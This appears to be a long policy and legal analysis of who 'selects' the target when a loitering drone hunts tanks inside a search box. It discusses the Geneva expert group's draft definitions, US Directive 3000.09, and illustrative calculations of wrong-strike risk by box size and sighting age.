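The drone in Case 1 may hit a different tank because the operator's identification stays reliable only while someone watches the vehicle (see the tracking row). If the scout drone keeps its camera on the tank and the operator can still call off the attack, the human share of the selection is larger, even though the attacking drone works the same way.

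In Case 3, the human completes only the steps that concern the class and the area, and the drone completes every step that concerns an individual vehicle.

Dividing the work can also leave part of it undone. In an ordinary dynamic strike, the person who approves the attack estimates the civilian harm around a target that others have already located. In Case 3, the operator can make that estimate only for the box as a whole, and the drone only compares vehicles with a profile, so nobody estimates the harm to civilians near the particular tank it finds, such as a family sheltering beside it.

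### A larger and a smaller machine share

The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars, shows how the drone's share of target selection can grow. Before launch, people decide that hostile air-defence radars are targets, assemble a library of their signals and set how certain a match must be. The Harpy then searches its area, compares the emissions it detects with the library and dives on a match. If the radar stops transmitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

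The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that can recognise targets in camera images. In normal use, the pilot chooses a type of target and assigns each bomb a specific target. Its manufacturer, Rafael, says users set their own policy on whether a bomb that cannot find its assigned target may attack something else. The bomb's share in target selection could therefore vary between missions.

Sari imagines such a weapon searching for mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns whose positions nobody knows. It would have to classify each vehicle, rank those that qualified, divide its attack among them and track each chosen vehicle until impact. People would still have approved the target classes, built the profiles and written the ranking criteria.

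He also thinks the machine's share depends on how it recognises a target. A Harpy responds to radar emissions, which are the defining feature of a radar. A camera-guided weapon relies on visual features that usually accompany a certain kind of vehicle, so more depends on how well those features distinguish real targets from everything else. The tank-hunting drone in the running example is closer to the camera-guided weapon, since it must infer "tank" from shape or heat. By that measure, it does more of the selecting than a Harpy, even though its operator sets much the same things before launch.

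### How the Geneva group has worded it

The expert group in Geneva has struggled with the same division, largely in debating whether to list "identify" alongside "select". In 2014 the ICRC listed acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking as separate functions, but a year later it defined "select" to include searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target. The group's first agreed conclusion, in 2019, referred to "identification, selection or engagement".

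The wording then changed repeatedly. Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) reproduces a draft that used only "select and engage", and Sari traces the later versions.

| Text | What the weapon can do without human intervention | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2024 | Select and engage | |
| 28 August 2024 | Identify, select and engage, or support these tasks | First provisional consensus on a definition |
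| 8 November 2024 | Identify and/or select, and engage | Support for these tasks no longer counts |
| 12 May 2025 | Select and engage | The chair explains that "select" includes identifying |
| 5 September 2025 | Identify, select and engage | Identification means scanning an area and matching objects with a profile |
| 18 December 2025 | Identify, select, and engage | The definition of identification goes, but human-set target parameters do not exempt a weapon |
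| 5 June 2026 | Identify, select, and engage | A weapon is exempt if people determine the specific target or group |

Each verb added with "and" can narrow the definition, because a weapon must then perform every function listed. Governments that wanted a broad definition worried that a manufacturer could escape it by giving a person a token role in one function. Others worried that the definition would cover weapons already in lawful use, such as homing missiles. At one session in 2025, supporters of "and" cited the 2019 conclusion in support, although it uses "or".

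American bills also differ in their wording. One in the U.S. Congress covers weapons that can "identify, select, or engage targets", which, read literally, would include a missile that only engages them. Another, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, keeps "select and engage".

Part of the difficulty in Geneva is that the group uses "identify" in at least five senses. In the weakest sense, a drone identifies an object when its sensor picks out something warm from its surroundings. In a stronger sense, it does so when that object matches the profile for tanks. Identifying could also mean recognising the same tank that the operator saw, which the drone in Case 1 cannot do. Engineers identify targets when they build the profile before the mission, and lawyers do so when they classify an object as a military objective. Sari finds that delegates now mostly mean matching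 an object with a profile.

### Broad and narrow readings of "select"

On the broad reading, which Sari prefers, selecting a target includes finding and identifying it as well as choosing it. A search-box drone then always does some of the selecting, because it searches and matches. The operator does some too, by choosing the class and the area.

On the narrow reading, identifying produces information about an object, while selecting means choosing what to do about it. If the drone meets one tank and strikes as soon as the readings match, a manufacturer could argue that it only identified the tank and that people made the choice when they programmed it to strike on a match. The drone might then fall outside a definition that requires all three functions. But if three tanks matched and the software ranked them, the same drone would plainly be choosing. It would be odd for a weapon's classification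 to depend on how many tanks it met.

Sari would say that the single-tank drone does make a choice, since he counts the decision to engage among the tasks a Harpy performs. But he also denies that the narrow reading leaves all selection to the machine. Selection in this sense is still a series of choices, and people make some of them before launch. The North Atlantic Council chooses between categories, staff choose which candidates to put forward, and the commander sets the order of priority.

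He argues against listing "identify" separately because giving people all of the selecting or all of the identifying leads to the same result. If people made every choice and the weapon only identified and engaged, it would be attacking targets that people had preselected. The same would be true in practice if people did all the identifying, including confirming the particular object. Some work, such as checking the quality of intelligence, also doesn't fit well under either "select" or "identify".

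### The wording of September 2026

After the June text, the group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, in which the definition had become paragraph 25. Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) describes the result as agreement among the convention's 128 member states on the basic elements of a definition. In August, the ICRC (2026) had called the definition "workable and principled" and urged governments not to narrow it.

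During the final session, the chair proposed inserting "specific" before "group of targets", and a United Nations transcript shows that Nigeria supported him. Hours before the report was adopted, he explained that a specific group is one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as "a particular formation that the personnel identified", according to an automatic United Nations transcript. A class of objects does not count if the weapon determines which of them to attack.

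That explanation fits the running cases closely. In Case 1 people have determined a single target, and the formation in Case 2 is almost exactly the chair's example of a specific group, so both cases appear to qualify for the exemption. In Case 3 people have determined only a class, so the drone stays within the definition.

However, the chair also said that the definition depends on what a system is capable of doing, whatever its purpose or main function. The drone has the same capability in all three cases. If capability alone decides, it is an autonomous weapon even when an operator sends it after one observed tank. If the exemption depends on how people use the weapon in a particular attack, the same drone can meet the definition on one flight but not the next. The chair asked governments to read the provisions together, but he did not say which should prevail when they conflict.

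In Case 2, if another unit's tanks have replaced the formation, the exemption would cover the attack the operator planned but not the one the drone carried out.

### How small can the human share become?

Sari's account describes military practice better than either all-or-nothing answer. Sari explains how a commander, an operator and a drone can each contribute to choosing a tank as the target, but does not say how much a person must contribute before "the human selected the target" is a fair description.

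Measuring the shares does not settle this, because the result depends on the measure. Suppose the enemy has 1,000 armoured vehicles along a front and ten of them are in the box. The operator's settings cut the pool from 1,000 to ten, and the drone cuts it from ten to one. Counted by vehicles ruled out, the operator made 990 of the 999 eliminations, or about 99 per cent. Counted by proportion, the operator made two tenfold cuts and the drone made one, so the operator did two thirds of the selecting. If only the choice among the ten vehicles in the box matters, the drone did all of the selecting.

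The first two figures also depend on how many vehicles the count starts with. If it started with 10,000 vehicles across the country, the operator's share would rise even though the operator had done nothing more. A staff officer could make almost any search-box strike look like a human selection by starting with a large enough pool.

There is good reason to give the last stage extra weight. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, points out that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead directly to a lethal strike. The same mistake by software that only advises people does harm only if someone acts on it. In NATO's deliberate process, a crew can still catch an error that everyone before it missed. In a search-box strike, nobody can catch the drone's mistake unless an operator is watching and has time to intervene.

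Sari replies that definitions should focus on how selection is divided between people and machines. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), a shorter version of his argument, he says the productive question is which selection tasks people perform before activation and which they delegate to the machine. He would return to "select and engage", read "select" broadly and keep the exemption for targets that people have determined. He thinks this would also prevent a weapon from falling outside the definition because of a token human contribution to one function.

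Asking who found the tank, who tracked it and who approved the attack distinguishes the three cases better than asking who "selected" it. The exemption also supplies a dividing line, since it requires a person to have determined the specific target rather than only a class of targets. Sari's position on Case 3 is therefore closer to the machine view than the word "divided" suggests, because the drone still counts as selecting its own target even though the operator contributes to the selection.

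The reply works less well for token approval. Under the exemption, someone could say that an operator who reflexively approves whatever vehicle the drone shows has determined the specific target. Excluding that case would mean deciding how much attention a person must give before their approval counts as determining the target, which is the original question of how much of the selection the human does.

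The reply also sets no minimum for operators who choose only a class of target. An operator who studies a valley and marks out a small box for tanks has performed the early stages of selection and left the individual choice to the weapon, and so has one who marks out a whole province for "military vehicles". Sari separately argues that the legal duty to verify targets limits what operators may delegate. For further limits, he looks to the Geneva group's idea of "context-appropriate" human involvement, which he says will remain "an empty shell" until governments specify which tasks they may hand to a machine and under what conditions.

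## How US Directive 3000.09 treats a search box

Sari's account does not specify how much a person must contribute before a strike counts as a human selection, but US military policy sets a minimum. Under Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), a weapon is semi-autonomous only if it is "intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An operator who names a class of vehicle has selected neither. By this standard, the operator in Case 3 has not selected the targets, however carefully they drew the box, and the drone is an autonomous weapon.

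### The terms in the glossary

The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous, not as a category between autonomous and semi-autonomous. Their operators can stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage but do not have to approve it. A drone that chooses which tank to attack within a search box is therefore autonomous even if its operator has a live video feed and an abort button.

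As long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets, software in a semi-autonomous weapon may find, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank the targets the operator has selected, time the shot and steer the weapon in the last seconds of flight. A drone that searches a box and then waits for approval meets this condition, because a person picks the vehicle before the drone attacks it.

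The directive defines target selection as identifying "an individual target or a specific group of targets for engagement". The words "for engagement" distinguish selection from the identification that a semi-autonomous weapon may do. A drone that marks a shape on the operator's screen as a probable tank has identified a potential target, but if it matches the shape to a target profile and dives, it has identified the target for engagement and therefore selected it.

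The Department of Defense accepts that machines can select targets. Its directive applies to guided munitions "capable of automated target selection", and officials must consider such a weapon's "target selection and engagement logic" before it enters formal development. This wording gives little support to the British argument of 2018 that a weapon working from preset parameters only detects its targets.

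A specific target group is a "discrete group of potential targets", such as one flight of enemy aircraft, one tank formation or one flotilla. The definition decides Case 3 because it excludes "a general class of targets or a specific type of target", even a type as narrow as one model of tank. An operator who narrows the drone's target class from "tanks and armoured personnel carriers" to a single model may well reduce mistakes, but the drone remains autonomous.

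### Why a box does not turn a class into a group

A defender of the human view could reply that "the armour in this box until half past two" is not a *general* class. The place and time limits narrow it to a handful of vehicles, perhaps fewer than a tank formation contains, and the directive does not expressly mention classes limited in this way.

Paragraph 1.2.a(1)(b) makes that reading very hard to defend. It requires enough testing and training to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match what commanders and operators intend. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from the operator. The paragraph covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so every autonomous weapon that complies with the directive has some equivalent of a search box and a time window. If those limits turned a target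 class into a specific target group, nearly all of these weapons would count as semi-autonomous, and the department's review process for autonomous weapons would apply to almost none of them.

The department's examples of a specific target group also differ from a bounded class because someone could point to the flight, formation or flotilla on a screen and say which craft belonged to it. In Case 3, the box may be empty at launch, so there may be no group for the operator to select.

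The paragraph gives no figures for area or time. A box of 20 square kilometres with a 30-minute window could satisfy it. So could a box the size of a province, if the commander intended an attack on that scale and tests showed that the weapon would stay inside the boundary. A smaller box reduces the number of things the drone can hit, which may make the weapon easier for officials to approve. It affects the weapon's classification only when it helps to confine the drone to a vehicle or group that somebody has already picked out.

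### What the 2012 text left open

The first version of the directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), used the phrase "specific target groups" without defining it. A programme manager in 2013 could have argued that all the tanks of one model in a given valley were such a group, and the glossary would not have ruled this out. When Work defended the CBU-105 in 2021, he relied on the same undefined phrase. His argument still holds under the later definition, because someone has located the column of vehicles before the aircraft releases the weapon, but an argument that the phrase covers any armour in an area would not.

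Michael Horowitz, then director of the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, said in Breaking Defense's *DoD’s update to autonomous weapons policy accounts for AI’s ‘dramatic’ future role* (2023) that one aim of the revision was "clarifying the language" so that people inside and outside the Pentagon would understand the directive the same way. The text grew from 15 pages to 24, but Breaking Defense reported that the revision added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Several of the changes still matter for a search box.

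| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific target group | No definition | A discrete group; a class or model does not qualify |
| Target selection | "Determination" that a target or group "is to be engaged" | "Identification" of a target or group "for engagement" |
| Limits on engagements | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| Loss of the radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not pick new targets | No separate rule |
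| Weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes | No mention | Senior review, unless another exemption applies |
| Waiver in urgent need | Cannot remove the legal review | No such exception |

The new definition of target selection replaces "determination" with "identification," which is easier to apply to a drone's sensor match. "Determination" suggests a decision, so a lawyer could have argued in 2012 that software matching heat and shape doesn't determine anything. The change probably didn't alter any weapon's classification, since the 2012 glossary also described autonomous weapons as ones that can select targets, but the new wording makes it harder to claim that only people select them.

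The department also removed "human" from "human operator" throughout the definitions. Both versions define an operator as a person, so the change is less significant than it looks.

The old rule on lost communications addressed a danger posed by any drone that faces radio jamming. Suppose a drone normally shows each candidate target to its operator and waits, but attacks on its own if jamming cuts the link. Under the 2012 text, this drone needed approval from senior officials because it broke the design rule for semi-autonomous weapons. It still needs senior approval under the 2023 text, but now because the fallback is an autonomous mode. The earlier wording was a plainer instruction for engineers.

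### Case 1 and the acquisition basket

When a homing missile locks on only after launch, the operator cannot guarantee that its sensor, the seeker, will pick up the right vehicle. The Department of Defense still classes the missile as semi-autonomous if the unit's tactics and procedures "maximize the probability" that the only targets in the acquisition basket, the area the seeker covers when it switches on, are those the operator selected.

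An operator firing at a tank parked behind a farm would therefore choose a route on which the seeker switches on close to the farm, check that no other armour is nearby and fire soon after the last sighting. The missile might still hit a different tank that had just arrived, a risk the rule tolerates. One weakness of the rule is that the department gives no minimum probability of hitting the intended tank. On a crowded battlefield, a unit could maximise that probability and still have a good chance of hitting the wrong tank.

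Case 1 follows the same pattern because the small box makes the drone unlikely to encounter a second tank. The drone has no record of the intended tank, but this does not disqualify it, since a missile that locks on after launch may not have one either.

However, the rule fits a loitering drone imperfectly. It refers to what the seeker can detect when it activates. A missile has only seconds left then, but a search-box drone may search for another half an hour. Read literally, the rule would cover only the first patch of ground the drone scans, which might be an empty field, and not the vehicles it detected later. A more sensible reading counts everything the drone could detect during the whole window as its basket.

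On that reading, the 30-minute window in Case 1 is too long for a moving tank, which can leave the box in a minute and a half. The operator could shorten the window to a few minutes, or keep the scout drone's camera on the tank and call off the attack if the tank drives away. A tank with a broken track cannot leave, so the remaining risk is that another tank drives into the box.

If the drone hits a second tank despite these precautions, the weapon does not become autonomous, because the directive's definition depends on what the weapon was intended to engage. The strike may not count as an "unintended engagement" either, because that term is defined by the intended targets "of U.S. military operations", and an enemy tank on the battlefield probably was one, even if nobody had chosen it for this drone.

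Under the basket rule, only other targets affect a weapon's classification. A civilian bus parked beside the tank would not change the classification, but it would matter a great deal under the law of war, so using a semi-autonomous weapon can still be unlawful.

### When the formation scatters

The department gives a tank formation as an example of a specific target group, so the six tanks in Case 2 qualified when the scout reported them. Noah Tan's example in Just Security (July 2026) covers what happens afterwards, when the formation scatters before a brigade's drone swarm arrives.

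To Tan, the attack seems to meet the definition at launch. He is uncertain whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks individually, even within the area the brigade assigned to it. Doing so would "arguably break the chain of human judgment" on which the original selection was based. He also finds it unclear whether, or how, the commander who approved the attack would be responsible if the drones struck unlawfully.

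Scattering does not seem to end the selection, though one could argue that it does because a formation is an arrangement of vehicles and that arrangement has gone. The operator wanted to destroy six particular tanks, and they are the same six tanks when they hide in separate woods. The glossary requires the group to be "discrete", meaning distinct from other things, but does not clearly require its members to stay close together.

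The more serious problem is that the drones cannot recognise the six tanks. While the tanks travel in a column, anything in it that matches the profile is very probably one of them. After they scatter, a drone that finds a single tank under a tree cannot tell whether it belongs to the reported formation or to another unit. This does no harm if the box holds no other armour, because every tank the drones destroy will be one the operator selected. But if a seventh tank has driven in, the drones may just as easily destroy that one.

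Case 2 is therefore semi-autonomous if the operator has good grounds to expect that the box still contains the six tanks and no other armour. This is much easier to establish if the tanks stay together, especially if a scout keeps watching them, but the absence of other tanks matters more than the distance between the six. If the report is 20 minutes old and the box covers 20 square kilometres, the operator's grounds are weak, since the six tanks could have crossed much of the area and others could have entered it.

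But if the drone team has orders to hit any other armour should the formation have gone, the attack is autonomous from the start, because the drone is not "intended to only engage" the selected group. This is true even if the drone finds all six tanks where the scout saw them.

Tan's swarm could also destroy more vehicles than the formation contains. If the brigade sends ten drones and each destroys a different vehicle, at least four must hit something outside the formation. To stay within the semi-autonomous category, the brigade would have to limit the number of strikes to six or have the drones stop once the formation was destroyed, which would require some way of detecting its destruction.

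Tan points out that the department repeats the word "particular" in its examples, which suggests that "any armored vehicle" would be too broad, but never explains how tightly bounded a group must be. He wants the department to expand the definition to cover cases like the scattered formation. A rule that a selection lapses after the group goes unseen for a set number of minutes would resolve many of these cases. The right number would depend on the terrain and the vehicles, so it probably belongs in each weapon's operating procedures.

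### One drone under two labels

The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets by itself, and as semi-autonomous if it is *intended* to engage only what an operator has selected. The drone in Case 1 meets both definitions because it can attack any matching tank and its operator intends it to attack one.

In Just Security, Tan resolves the overlap by treating a weapon as fully autonomous when it is "able and authorized" to select and engage targets without human intervention. The word "authorized" is not in the directive's definition, but Tan's reading matches how the Pentagon appears to treat drones such as the Altius, which can reportedly do more than their users let them do. Under a test based on capability alone, the department would also have to call many ordinary homing missiles autonomous, because they can hit a vehicle that nobody chose.

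The Department of Defense addresses part of the overlap by considering a weapon's modes of operation. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which it is intended to function autonomously. If the department buys a drone that can either wait for approval or strike as soon as it finds a match, and intends crews to use both settings, the drone needs the review even if one brigade always waits for approval.

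However, Cases 1, 2 and 3 all use the same setting, so something outside the drone must keep Case 1 semi-autonomous. Under its rule for homing missiles, the department accepts procedures as a way to keep a weapon semi-autonomous. A military service could therefore, in principle, field a search-box drone as semi-autonomous under written instructions requiring a recent sighting, a small box and a short time window. A crew could then turn a Case 1 mission into a Case 3 mission by entering a larger box.

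The directive makes the combatant commanders, who run US military operations in each region of the world, responsible for preventing that. They must use each weapon in line with its approval as autonomous or semi-autonomous, and not let anyone use it outside the exempt categories without specific approval. A crew that flew Case 3 with a drone approved only for Case 1 would break the policy even though the drone itself had not changed.

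Much then depends on who states the intention and when. Before formal development and again before fielding, the department wants officials to document any conclusion that a weapon does not need senior review. A working group from the policy, legal, testing and other offices can advise on weapons whose status is unclear, but only if a service or agency asks. A programme office that wants its drone in the field quickly has a reason to describe it as semi-autonomous. Tan similarly complains that manufacturers will describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

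### Review, exemptions and waivers

A drone meant for missions like Case 3 normally needs two rounds of approval, each by three senior officials, if it is classed as autonomous. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest officer in the US armed forces, take part in both. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

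In the first round, the officials check that the design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement, that the drone will keep to the intended time and area, and that its selection logic accounts for risks to "non-targets" such as the bus beside the tank. They also need plans for realistic tests and a preliminary legal review. By the second round, the developers must have shown that operators understand the weapon's limits and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves unexpectedly.

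The reviewers accept that a drone may make mistakes. In 2023 the Department of Defense added to its definition of failure an explanation that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". Minimising failures expressly does not mean removing all risk by never engaging a target.

The officials may also have to review an approved drone again if engineers substantially change its algorithms, or if the department plans to use it against different targets or in different surroundings. A drone approved for hunting tanks in open desert could need a new approval before a unit used it against lorries in a town. For a search-box drone, this second review may be a more useful safeguard than the label, since the target profile and the surroundings largely determine what the drone might hit by mistake.

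The directive exempts three kinds of autonomous weapon from the review:

- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed platforms against attacks that are very fast or very numerous, such as a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

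The first two exemptions cover attacks only on equipment, not on people. Case 3 ordinarily falls outside the list because a drone that searches a valley for tanks to destroy is attacking, not defending. The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is looser than the one for crewed platforms because it does not require the incoming attack to be fast or to come in large numbers. Someone could try to use it for a supervised search-box drone by describing the mission as protecting a convoy of robotic lorries. Protecting the convoy would have to be the real reason for the mission, but the text does not state how far from the lorries the drone may search.

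In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. Any one of four senior officials can request the waiver. The 2012 directive excluded the legal review from the waiver, and the 2023 version omits that exclusion. But a separate paragraph of the 2023 version still requires the armed services to review the legality of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon they acquire or modify, and the waiver does not apply to that requirement.

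A waiver removes a step in the approval process but doesn't change the definition of an autonomous weapon, so a drone fielded under one would still be autonomous in Case 3. Section 1061 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires the department to report such waivers to Congress. This is a weaker check than a power to refuse them, but it should ensure that a waiver for a search-box drone is known outside the Pentagon.

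Little public evidence shows how often the review happens. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service report, according to which no weapon was known to have been through it. Search weapons such as CAPTOR and TASM came before the directive, and the department may since have classed newer ones as semi-autonomous or kept their reviews secret. The report is also seven years old, so it is weak evidence about drones in 2026.

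The directive requires AI in weapons to follow the department's ethical principles for AI, which include reliability and the ability to switch off a system that misbehaves. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, had found that military AI projects do not always follow the Pentagon's guidelines closely. The projects it surveyed included target-recognition weapons. The finding does not show that any project avoided a required senior review, but it is a reason not to assume that practice matches the written policy.

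### No ban and no human in the loop

The directive does not ban particular weapons, although Lawfare reports that people inside and outside the Pentagon widely believe it does. An American unit may fly Case 3 lawfully and within the policy if officials have approved the drone for such missions and the attack complies with the law of war. Tan reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, although the text makes them conditional on approval. His reading may describe the current situation accurately, since he knows of no report of such a deployment, but he adds that the department has never said so directly.

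The directive requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who must approve each strike. Tan notes that the directive's phrase has no formal definition. He cites a 2016 statement in which the US mission to the United Nations explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgement varies with the weapon's environment.

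A commander in Case 3 could meet the standard by studying the valley, excluding the village and choosing a short window, without seeing the tank that the drone eventually hits. Under the directive, then, an operator can exercise enough judgement over an attack without having selected its target, though people often confuse the two in arguments about search boxes. The operator's careful thought helps to justify the strike, but it does not make the weapon semi-autonomous.

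The directive applies to the Department of Defense, including the armed services and regional commands. It does not bind Ukraine, even when a Ukrainian brigade flies an American drone. Sales and transfers abroad go through the Pentagon's export procedures, where officials can consider how a weapon works, but receiving the weapon does not commit a foreign army to the American definitions. Analysts can still use those definitions to compare its attacks.

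### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. As of early December no replacement appears to be public, so the 2023 definitions are the latest available.

The memorandum does not mention target selection or specific target groups, and it gives no instructions about the definitions. Its general aims could support different changes in an update. It tells national security agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", a phrase that some officials might apply to the senior review. It also requires AI to be "steerable" and "controllable", and it defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective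 action when needed.

That definition could affect a search-box drone that flies without a radio link. Its operator can set the box and read the damage report, but cannot watch the search or correct it. If the Pentagon required controllability throughout the flight, the drone might not meet the requirement even in Case 1. If corrections between flights were enough, it could meet the requirement in all three cases. Neither reading would establish who selected the target, because the requirement concerns what the operator can do about a mistake.

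On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the 2027 defence authorisation act that would turn the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The Pentagon can currently rewrite that process by itself. The draft would also require weapons to allow human supervision, a way to intervene or end an attack, and fail-safes that enable manual control. A drone without a link could find it harder to meet these requirements than those of the present directive, which allows officials to approve autonomous weapons that nobody supervises in flight.

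The same draft would have the armed forces keep records of target selection data and logic, and collect reports of failures and near misses. The Arms Control Association adds that the office that tests these weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two thirds, so the department might struggle to apply the stricter tests. In Case 1, if the drone stored the images and position of the vehicle it struck, investigators could still compare them with the scout's video to find out whether it had hit the tank the operator selected.

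## How box size and search time change what gets hit

Under the American directive, a small search box counts as human target selection only if it restricts the drone to a target that somebody has already chosen. How small the box has to be depends on how far the target can move before the drone finds it and how many other things in the box could trigger an attack. Both can be roughly estimated with fairly simple arithmetic.

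### How far the target can move

After a time t, a vehicle traveling at speed v is at most vt from where it was last seen. If it could have gone in any direction, it is somewhere in a circle of area π(vt)². A tank moving at 30 km/h covers 1 km in two minutes, so the circle's area is about 3 km². In 20 minutes, ten times as long, the tank covers 10 km and the area grows a hundredfold, to about 314 km².

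In Case 2 the scout's report is 20 minutes old, and the box covers about 6 per cent of that circle. The circle is an outer limit, since tanks may stop under the nearest trees, and rivers or minefields rule out some of the ground. An operator who knows that the formation was heading for a particular bridge can narrow the search much further. Without such knowledge, a 20 km² box around the last sighting allows for about five minutes of movement at 30 km/h. In Case 1 a tank in the middle of the 500-metre box can reach the nearest edge in 30 seconds at that speed.

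Naval planners have long used the same circle, which the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC, 2024) calls the "area of uncertainty" around a warship's last known position. The Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s, was built to search such an area. A crew fired it towards a ship whose bearing and approximate range they knew. Work explains that if the missile had found nothing by the end of that flight, it used its radar to search the area the ship could have reached at full speed since launch.

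That area could be very large. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a technical history of the missile, gives TASM a range of 460 km and a speed of 880 km/h, so a flight to maximum range took about 31 minutes. A ship moving at 30 knots (56 km/h) could travel 29 km in that time and be anywhere in roughly 2,650 km² of sea, more than 130 times the area of the box in Case 2. The missile flew a snaking path, using its own radar and detecting signals from the ship's. The Navy retired it in the early 1990s without ever firing it in combat.

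### The chance of hitting the wrong thing

The larger the area a weapon searches, the more likely it is to mistake something else for the target before it finds the target. Jacques (2002), at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, calculated this risk in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis* for weapons that search an area and attack the first object they classify as a target.

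Suppose a box of area A contains one real target, which is equally likely to be anywhere in it. The drone has one warhead and always recognises the target when it sees it. The box also contains wrong objects, which would trigger the drone by mistake, scattered at random with an average of η per square kilometre. If there are five lorries per square kilometre and the drone mistakes one in a hundred for a tank, η is 0.05.

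The calculation has three steps:

1. The chance that the drone searches an area a without meeting a wrong object is e^(−ηa), the standard result for objects scattered independently of one another.
2. The chance that the real target lies in the next small strip, of area da, is da/A.
3. The drone hits the target in that strip only if both things happen. Adding up the strips across the whole box gives (1/A)∫₀ᴬ e^(−ηa) da, which equals (1 − e^(−ηA))/(ηA).

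*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) adds a formula for the chance of a wrong strike. When recognition of the real target is perfect, this is 1 minus the chance of hitting the real target, because a drone that searches the whole box must hit either the target or something else. If the box holds no real target, the chance of a wrong strike is 1 − e^(−ηA).

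The following figures assume an η of 0.05, which means one wrong object per 20 km² on average. This value is invented for illustration and does not describe any actual drone.

| Search box | Wrong objects expected | Drone hits the real target | Drone hits a wrong object | Wrong strike if the box holds no real target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 km² (Case 1) | 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 km² | 0.1 | 95% | 5% | 10% |
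| 20 km² (Cases 2 and 3) | 1 | 63% | 37% | 63% |
| 160 km² | 8 | 12.5% | 87.5% | over 99.9% |

The figure 63 per cent appears twice in the third row only because the two formulas give the same answer when exactly one wrong object is expected. The last column matters most for Case 3, where the operator does not know whether the box contains a tank. If there is no tank, a drone searching 20 km² is more likely than not to attack a wrong object.

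Both formulas depend only on ηA, the number of wrong objects expected in the box. A box twice the size with half as many wrong objects per square kilometre carries the same risk, so area alone doesn't make a box tight. To hit the right target 95 per cent of the time, the operator needs a box that contains about 0.1 wrong objects on average, which could be 1 km² beside a busy junction or 100 km² of empty desert.

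### How often the drone makes mistakes

Jacques plots error rates from 0.001 to 0.1 per square kilometre. Over that range, the chance of hitting the real target in a 20 km² box falls from 99 per cent to 43 per cent. For a 50 km² box, the chance of success drops quickly once the rate passes 0.01. Jacques reports that earlier analyses had found the error rate to be the most critical factor in the success of such weapons.

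The rate of false attacks depends on the target and the surroundings as well as on the sensor. Jacques notes that a search for a Scud missile launcher in the desert would produce far fewer false attacks than a search for a command van near a motorway junction. This may help explain a pattern in SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017). The report identified four loitering weapons then in service, all Israeli, that could find and attack targets entirely by themselves. Users seemed to reserve the fully autonomous mode for attacks on air defences, where the weapon homes in on radar signals. Against armoured vehicles, they seemed to prefer keeping an operator who could call off the attack.

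A drone that fails to recognise the real target is also more likely to make a wrong strike, because it flies past the target and keeps searching. If the drone recognises a real tank only 80 per cent of the time, the chance of a wrong strike in the 20 km² box rises from 37 to 42 per cent, according to the formulas of Kish and colleagues.

Rosario's US Air Force thesis, *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (2007), uses the same model of one target among randomly scattered false ones. This is weak confirmation, since Jacques and Pachter both sat on the thesis committee. The model is a reasonable way to see how risk grows with area, but its percentages are only as accurate as the error rate used.

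### An old sighting and a large box

When a target can move, an older sighting means a larger area to search and more chances for the drone to mistake something else for the target. Suppose an operator wants to hit one tank that can travel at 30 km/h, and sets the drone to search the whole circle the tank could have reached. With the same invented error rate, and assuming the tank stops when the search begins, the drone hits the tank 93 per cent of the time if the sighting is two minutes old, 64 per cent after five minutes, 25 per cent after ten and 6 per cent after twenty.

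If the operator keeps the box at 20 km² even though the report is 20 minutes old, the tank will probably be outside it. Assuming the tank is equally likely to be anywhere in the 314 km² circle, the drone has a 4 per cent chance of hitting it, a 62 per cent chance of hitting something else and a 34 per cent chance of finding nothing to attack. Searching the whole circle raises the chance of hitting the tank by only about two percentage points, and raises the chance of hitting something else to 94 per cent. Neither box size works well, so the operator needs a more recent report.

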